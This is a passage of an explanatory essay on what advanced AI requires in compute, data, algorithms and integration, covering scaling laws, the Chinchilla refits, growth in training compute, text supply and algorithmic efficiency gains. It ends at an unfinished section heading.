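# The conditions for advanced AI and the gradual emergence of autonomy in deployed software

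## Background: models, software systems and necessary conditions

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means software that can match skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work. Developers build today's leading candidates around large language models, which are mathematical functions that predict text. Making such a model requires computing power, data and algorithms. To do much more than answer questions, the model also needs integration, which means connecting it to memory, tools and working procedures. Forecasters disagree about how scarce each of these inputs is. People who worry about controlling AI pay more attention to the connections, because the same model can be used in a chatbot that answers one question and in a program that works toward a goal all night.

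### How a language model is trained and run

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure, called the architecture, for combining them with the input. Training sets the parameters.

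Karpathy, in *microgpt*, reduces the whole procedure to 200 lines of Python. The training data is a list of 32,000 first names, the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, and the model has 4,192 parameters, which begin as random numbers. Training then repeats one cycle:

1. The program picks a name, say "emma", and runs the model at each position in it.
2. At each position it notes the probability p that the model gave to the letter that really comes next, and computes a loss, −ln p. The loss is zero if p was 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.
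3. It averages the loss over the name and works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, and by how much.
4. It shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

With 27 tokens, blind guessing gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 cycles the loss falls to about 2.37, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 9%, compared with under 4% for guessing. At that loss, the model can produce plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karia".

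Running a trained model is called inference, and it does not change the model's parameters. A program gives the model some text, draws one token from the probabilities it returns, adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a stop marker. Chatbots produce replies in the same way. Karpathy describes a ChatGPT conversation as a "funny looking" document that the model continues.

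Large models differ from this toy in scale and in the later stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a release from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents both unusually fully. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are used to compute any one token. Pre-training repeated the next-token cycle described above over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, updating the parameters once per 34 million tokens, or 450,000 times in all. Mid-training continued on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Post-training then changed the objective. The model worked in a software sandbox, used a search engine or talked with a simulated user, a checking program scored the outcome, and each update favoured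 whatever had led to success. The model still produces one token at a time, but training has now selected those tokens partly for getting tasks done, not only for resembling the training text.

### The model and the program around it

A trained model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a "stateless inference engine". A chatbot seems to remember what a user wrote ten minutes ago because an ordinary program stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model again with each new message.

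Actions work the same way. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting. The program around the model, known as the scaffold, sends the model the request and a description of the available tools, one of which reads the calendar. The model returns text that names this tool in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the calendar query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next output may name a tool that changes a calendar entry, and the scaffold runs that too. The scaffold has moved the meeting by running the tools that the model named in its two outputs. If a developer deletes the line of code that runs the second tool, the model can no longer move meetings, even though its parameters haven't changed.

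In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and over 80 policy and standards documents and found the boundary between models and systems poorly defined. They propose that a model is the trained parameters plus their architecture, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface to some environment and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, standing instructions and a searchable store of documents are part of the system, while a small set of extra trained parameters added to the model is part of the model. A filter that screens outputs can be part of either, depending on whether training produced it.

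Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case, AlienChat, in which a court distinguished between an application and its underlying model. The court convicted the developers of the chat application over obscene material and attributed the fault to them rather than to the model, because components they had added had elicited the output.

### The four inputs

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used on a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per training token, which puts pre-training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is used to build a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments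 took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

The data used to train a language model is mostly text. Scaling laws describe how the amount a developer needs depends on the amount of compute used. The text can be synthetic, meaning that software generated or rewrote it, as with about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens. Post-training instead needs tasks whose results a program can check.

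Algorithms include the architecture, the training procedure and anything else that determines how much performance a given amount of compute yields. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure, the cost of matching OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

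Integration is the work of connecting a model to memory, tools, data, permissions and working procedures so that it can do tasks. It takes programming and organisation more than computation, and part of it is not technical. Foster distinguishes what a system can do from what it is authorised to do. For example, software may be able to delete a database even though nobody has authorised it to do so for the current task.

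### What "necessary" can mean

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. Air, for example, is necessary for human life but not sufficient.

Complete lists of conditions are harder to write than they look. In *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, Swartz (1997) describes a textbook that listed five conditions as jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. His students added many others, including that the listener must not be deaf and that the tape must not be at the end of its reel. A list of four inputs for advanced AI can be extended in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues also count the labour of human researchers as an input, and electricity, capital and government permission could be added too. So proving that all four inputs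 will be plentiful would not show that advanced AI must follow.

One item on the textbook's list, good batteries, was not even strictly necessary, as Swartz points out, since a Walkman also runs from a mains adapter. What it needs is a power source. Claims about AI slip in just this way, because "necessary" has at least three readings:

- *In principle*: no possible way of building advanced AI does without the condition.
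- *For present methods*: nobody can build it without the condition using the techniques now in use.
- *By a given date*: no route that could be finished by then does without it.

The claim that advanced AI needs trillions of tokens of training text is probably false in principle. People acquire language and expertise from a tiny fraction of that amount, although evolution and the senses may supply some of what the text would otherwise have to. The claim looks true for present methods, since even the smallest K2-Horizon model, meant for phones, was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Whether it will still hold at a date such as the end of 2028 depends on whether someone finds a method that learns from far less text and gets it working at scale by then. A forecaster can therefore consistently agree that the condition is not necessary in principle and bet that it will hold at that date.

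The wording of the condition matters as much as how it is read. If it specifies trillions of tokens of *human-written* text, it is harder to defend even for present methods, because much of the K2-Horizon data was synthetic. But the models that generate synthetic text generally learned from human text, so present methods may still depend on human text indirectly.

A deadline can also make something necessary that the method alone does not require. The K2 team trained on NVIDIA H200 chips. One such chip, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 170 years to do the pre-training arithmetic, even if the model fit in its memory, which it does not. Memory aside, developers need a large cluster to finish the model within a year.

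Philosophers have a weaker notion that often fits these cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains J. L. Mackie's 1965 proposal that a cause is typically an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though other sets would also have sufficed. Huge text corpora are plausibly indispensable to the set that developers now use, but it is much harder to find out whether another set would suffice without them.

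### Independence and substitution

People who call compute and data "separate conditions" can mean two unrelated things.

They may mean statistical independence, where learning that condition A holds leaves the probability of condition B unchanged, so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that compute keeps growing at its present rate until 2030, and a 50% chance that developers find enough good data. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 30%. If instead the chance of finding the data is 70% when compute keeps growing and 20% when it does not, the overall chance of finding it is still 50%, but the chance of both rises to 42%.

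Or they may mean that one input cannot replace the other in production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, and the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck, meaning that its shortage limits output no matter how much of the other inputs is added. Cunningham and colleagues treat labour, data and each kind of compute as a possible bottleneck on AI progress.

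Whether two inputs can replace each other tells us little about whether their failures are independent, and vice versa. A baker's flour and oven are complements, since a second oven cannot replace flour, but a failed flour delivery and a broken oven are independent events. A gas heater and an electric heater can replace each other, yet one storm can knock out both. Compute and data could easily be complements whose supplies rise and fall together, since the same investors pay for both. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, more capable AI raises revenue, which buys more chips and more data. Showing that compute cannot replace data therefore does not show that the two probabilities may be multiplied.

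### Capability, generality and autonomy

"Advanced" can also refer to several different properties. Capability is how well a system performs a task, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can perform, and autonomy is the degree to which it starts, directs and continues its activity without human decisions. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind scheme for grading progress toward artificial general intelligence, also separates these properties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the scheme as grading performance and breadth and treating autonomy as a further dimension.

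Each can occur without the other two. A theorem prover that takes in a mathematical statement and returns a proof or nothing might outdo every living mathematician, yet be useless for anything else and idle between requests. A modest chatbot can answer questions about tax, cooking and French verbs, though none expertly, and then waits for the next message. Foster's example of autonomy alone is the Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the actual state of a group of servers with the desired state and applies fixed corrective steps when they differ. It can run for years with nobody watching, but it has no other skill. Foster does not count it as an agent (a system that chooses actions in several steps toward a goal and adjusts them to what it observes) because a developer set its responses in advance.

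Published scales do not always make these distinctions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy in steps up to full autonomy. A system at their lowest level can carry out a single automated task, and a system at the next level can carry out a range of tasks. That step seems to add breadth at least as much as independence from people. The server program would rank near the bottom of this scale no matter how long it had run unattended.

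One question is which of four inputs (compute, data, algorithms and integration) advanced AI needs, and whether we can treat them as separate conditions. A linked question is whether ordinary software can come to pursue goals autonomously through small additions such as memory, tools, triggers and permissions, without anyone having built an autonomous system at any single step.

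## How computing power and data jointly limit what a model learns

Researchers have measured the joint effect of compute and data more carefully than that of any other pair of inputs. Until 2022, most developers used extra compute to train larger models and kept the amount of training text roughly constant. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether this approach was the best use of a fixed amount of compute by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

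### The scaling law

They summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the finished model's average loss per token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants, which the researchers chose to fit their results:

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody could always know the next word of a text.
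- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and α sets how fast.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text. It shrinks as D grows, and β sets how fast.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Two of the six run the model on the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

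The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose a developer has only one trillion tokens. The data term is then 410.7 / (10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.18. A larger model shrinks the size term toward zero but does not change the data term, so the loss cannot fall below 1.69 + 0.18 = 1.87, however much compute the developer adds. A model with ten billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.03, and one with a trillion parameters, which takes a hundred times the compute, reaches 1.90.

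Doubling the training text from one trillion to two trillion tokens cuts the data term to 0.15 and lowers the minimum loss any model can reach to 1.84. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on two trillion tokens can match the minimum for one trillion. Model size also limits the loss, since a model with ten billion parameters stays above 1.85 however much text it is trained on.

Differences of a few hundredths in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher.

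Another way to see the joint limit is to fix a target loss, say 1.90, and ask what it takes to get there with the original constants:

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | no size is enough | – |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 trillion | 165 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 trillion | 59 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 trillion | 31 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

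At this level of performance, increasing the training data from one trillion tokens to two cuts the compute needed to a quarter, while increasing it from four trillion to eight does not reduce it at all. The minimums are about 570 billion tokens and 4.6 billion parameters, but a developer at either minimum would need an infinite amount of the other input. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the number of parameters, and vice versa.

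### How later refits changed the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. This change from earlier practice counts as an algorithmic gain because it lowers loss without extra compute. But the constants in their formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while their other methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla.

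Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why by reading 240 of the original results off a published chart and repeating the fit. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding the constants for publication had also made the predictions worse. The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter. In the worked example, they raise the floor from 1.87 to 1.90, and doubling the data then lowers it to 1.88.

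Later studies have supported the equal-growth rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 even though the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a different chart and also confirmed equal growth.

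The constants are less stable, partly because they depend on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports an E of 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. The formula also predicts less accurately the further it is extended beyond the fitted runs, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). In one set of training runs, the alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error by more than half when extrapolating to larger models or to more data. These errors matter because the largest runs of 2026 are probably some 400,000 times bigger than the biggest in the original fixed-compute experiments, which used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. I would trust the formula's general shape, in which a shortage of either model size or data limits how far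 the loss can fall, much more than its predictions to the second decimal place at today's scale.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed *training* budget, which doesn't count the computing needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users would rather have a smaller model that costs less to run, and will train it on far more text than the ratio suggests. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 650 tokens for each parameter it uses on a given token. Training this way uses up text faster than following the original law would.

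### How fast compute is growing

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The 90% range for the annual rate is fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run listed is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers now rarely publish how much computing power they use to train their models, so outsiders estimate it from the chips. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 200,000 NVIDIA H100s, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, running for three months at 40% of their top speed. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a plausible amount of training compute for the biggest models of 2026.

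The computing power used in training runs is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. A single run can therefore keep to its trend only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, put that share at about 2.5%. If runs keep growing fivefold and installed capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share will double every year and pass 100% in a little over five years. Growth in training runs has to slow before then, unless chip production speeds up.

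### Power, chips and capital

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
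| Unavoidable delays in each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The overall estimate was that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, with power as the first limit and chips as the next. If compute grew fivefold each year for four more years from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly four times the estimate.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the run required 27 megawatts of power capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes divide the larger run's power requirement by 24, to about 6 gigawatts. The largest AI data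 centres of 2026 are approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

The assumption about longer runs seems weakest to me. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that this source of growth may end around 2027. Developers don't want to spend a year training a model that newer methods will surpass before it is finished. If runs don't become three times as long, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts.

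Researchers also disagree about how well very large clusters can work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that, with the technology of its time, a three-month run larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would spend more time moving numbers between chips than calculating with them. This limit is well below the bottom of the table's range for delays, though better networking or longer runs would raise it.

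Capital may be the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. So far the two have grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, whose spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double that spending every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this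 is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

Even if spending stopped growing, computing power would keep increasing for years, though more slowly, because the stock of chips would still grow and each new generation would be better than the last. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) expects the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, growing nearly fourfold a year up to 2028 and a little over twofold a year afterwards.

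### How much text is left

The scaling law gives the amount of text such runs would need. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so training compute is 6ND = 0.3D². Text therefore needs to grow only with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text must grow about 2.2-fold each year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs roughly 800 trillion tokens.

*AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, faster than the square-root rule requires. A corpus that started at 15 trillion tokens in 2026, the size of K2-Horizon's, and grew at that rate would pass 100 trillion tokens in 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI likewise expects that leading developers could use up public human text before 2030, and sooner if they keep training small models on extra data.

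The estimate in the data row of the table above is higher because it includes images, video and audio, which might triple the supply, and allows for several passes over the same material. After adjusting for quality, the estimate is equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The fifty-fold range is reasonable because nobody knows how much of the web is worth training on, or how many words of text one minute of video is worth.

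Nesov is more pessimistic because developers now build sparse models, such as K2-Horizon, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparsity makes training more efficient but also raises the best ratio of tokens to active parameters, to about 240 when a model uses one parameter in thirty. On these assumptions, the best amount of text for the largest model of 2028 would be about 4.5 times what is available, and for the largest model of 2031 about 15 times.

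Researchers disagree about whether such a shortfall would hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that treats scarce high-quality data as a likely bottleneck, and other work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Some forecasts don't address the question. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy, omits the availability and quality of data and acknowledges this as a limitation.

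### Repeated text, synthetic data and practice tasks

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to reuse it. Hoffmann and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. Experiments with smaller models suggest that the first few passes are worth nearly as much as fresh text, and that the benefit then fades as the model has less left to learn from each page. If four passes over a trillion tokens were as good as four trillion new ones, the floor in the worked example would drop from 1.87 to 1.81. Nesov finds four or five passes plausible. Repetition would make up only part of the 2031 model's 15-fold shortfall, so the forecast combines about four passes over the text with a model about four times larger than it would be with unlimited data.

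Developers could in principle generate any amount of synthetic data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is producing new information. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article can explain it more clearly or from another angle, which may help the next model learn it. But the rewrite contains no reliable facts beyond those in the article and the first model's own training data.

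New information can enter training if something outside the model checks its output, as in K2-Horizon's post-training. The checker can run code against tests or compare a mathematics answer with the known solution. A task, a place to attempt it and a checker together form a reinforcement learning environment, and training in one needs very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to produce trillions of tokens of training material.

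This turns a shortage of data partly into a demand for computing power. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the checker accepts only one attempt in ten, each accepted token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, more than three times as many as training on it requires. The environment and the checker also need computing power. Someone has to build the tasks too, and in many fields no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. A developer can use another model to judge a business plan, for example, but then that model's mistakes affect the training.

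Epoch AI concludes that data will probably not stop compute from scaling before 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough. I think the case for synthetic data is strong in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and weaker elsewhere. More data does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not put it clearly ahead of smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, but we can't separate the causes by comparing different companies' products.

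### What a child's experience implies

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary a lot, but ten million words a year is toward the high end. At that rate, a twelve-year-old has heard 120 million words, or about 160 million tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on 5 trillion tokens, some 30,000 times as many. Reading doesn't close the gap, since someone who reads three hours a day at 300 words a minute gets through about a billion words in fifty years.

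With the original constants, 160 million tokens would leave even an infinitely large model with a loss of about 3.8, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of around 2%. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the range of the experiments. Still, a model that poor at prediction could not hold a sensible conversation, while twelve-year-olds can, so the law's constants describe one way of learning rather than a limit on learning in general.

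The common reply that evolution did most of the training beforehand has some merit. The human genome can contain the plan for a brain that learns quickly, but not anything like the content of a training corpus. Its roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, while the parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. On this view, evolution was more like a very long search for a good algorithm than a stock of data. Nobody knows whether researchers can find something comparable with a much shorter search.

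Others suggest that children need so few words to learn a language because they also learn from their senses. If the eyes send the brain roughly ten million bits a second, a four-year-old has taken in around 70 trillion bytes, about as much as K2-Horizon's entire pre-training text. But much of that signal is repetitive, and children born blind still become fluent speakers. Vision may well help children learn about the physical world, but it can't be the main reason they need so few words.

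The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect, because part of their training text goes toward a breadth of knowledge that no twelve-year-old has, including tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages. But that breadth doesn't explain why a person can become expert in a single field after reading so much less about it than a model does.

The remaining factor is the way people learn. Children choose what to pay attention to, try things out, ask questions and get corrections on their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning has some of these features, but developers apply it to models that have already read trillions of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for training methods with higher exponents, and noted that theory might allow a β as high as 0.5. If β rose to 0.5 and B stayed the same, the data term for a child's 160 million tokens would be 0.03, compared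 with 0.18 for a trillion tokens under the original constants. In practice B might rise too. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a higher β came with a B five times as large, so the data term at a trillion tokens only halved.

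## How algorithms raise efficiency, and why the gain depends on scale

Better training methods let a developer reach a given loss with less compute. Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to get the same improvement with the old method. If an old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2. In these measurements, the "algorithm" includes the architecture, the training procedure, how compute is split between model size and the amount of training text, and sometimes the choice of text.

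### One number or a function

Most published efficiency gains are single numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute C and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). A single multiplier is the value of f at one scale, and it applies at every scale only if f is constant.

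Suppose a method's efficiency multiplier, f, is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 40 at 10²⁴. A university group that tests the method on small models finds a modest improvement, while a large company that tests it on large models finds a very large one, and both have measured correctly. If compute budgets grow over several years, the measured multiplier rises each year, which looks like a stream of new inventions even though the method has not changed.

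The choice of target can have a similar effect. One way to measure progress in image recognition is to track how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy falls. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that this compute halves every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure for language models. They collected the size, amount of training text and loss on standard test texts for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They applied the scaling law and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and text, by an amount that grows exponentially with the publication date. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their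 estimates imply an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold.

Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure. No comparison within their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some innovations might work only at certain scales. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

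Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also found that the fit assumes all developers have equally good methods at a given date. But some have better methods than others, and a developer's methods may influence how much compute it buys. The fit can then attribute gains from better methods to compute, or the reverse. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 estimate, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

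### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experimenting on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
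|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | decides how far to shift each parameter | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| Activation function | lets the network compute more than weighted sums | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | shrinks the shifts as training goes on | under 1.05 |

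Earlier studies had assumed that such gains multiply, but these did not. If they had, four of the changes made since 2017 would together have given a gain of 3.55, but a transformer with all four reverted was only 1.33 times less efficient. The researchers then included the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the gains gave a total of 21.7, but the researchers measured 7.9. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later changes.

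Their explanation is that components fit each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the effect is less certain than the two headline numbers suggest, because the 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

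Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took values from other studies. These were about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (the sparse design that K2-Horizon uses), up to 3 for better text and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain is about 76, and the historical estimate is 290 times larger.

### Why transformers pull further ahead

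To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of compute, C, and put the loss of a perfect predictor at 1.9. The transformer's loss above that minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.093, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067.

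The small difference between those exponents compounds as compute grows. Ten times more compute cuts the transformer's excess loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match a tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, the LSTM's compute must grow about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each such increase. On the fitted curves, the efficiency gain is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, it is about 77-fold. With its later components reverted, the transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so those components contribute nearly the same small gain at every scale.

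A second change, increasing model size and training text together, also raises efficiency more at larger scales. Many developers had followed a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which put most extra compute into larger models, before Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the two should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used the Hoffmann formula to calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. By their equation, the gain from switching is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and over 40 at 10²⁵. The last value is unreliable because the equation uses the original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and Ho and colleagues put the gain at only 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

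Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives most of the missing factor:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Hoffmann rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better text, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for it.

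### How much rests on extrapolation

The largest of these training runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-operations rule, while the main result is for runs about 65,000 times larger. If the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the difference between their exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would range from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

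The LSTM's exponent is probably the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. Epoch AI raises a more general worry that the dependence on scale could itself change with scale. It also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that the two changes cannot explain.

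Other evidence suggests that 88% may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The total of 3,360 is therefore a rough guess, but the finding that large budgets get more out of the transformer is better supported.

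### Why compute and algorithms are not separate conditions

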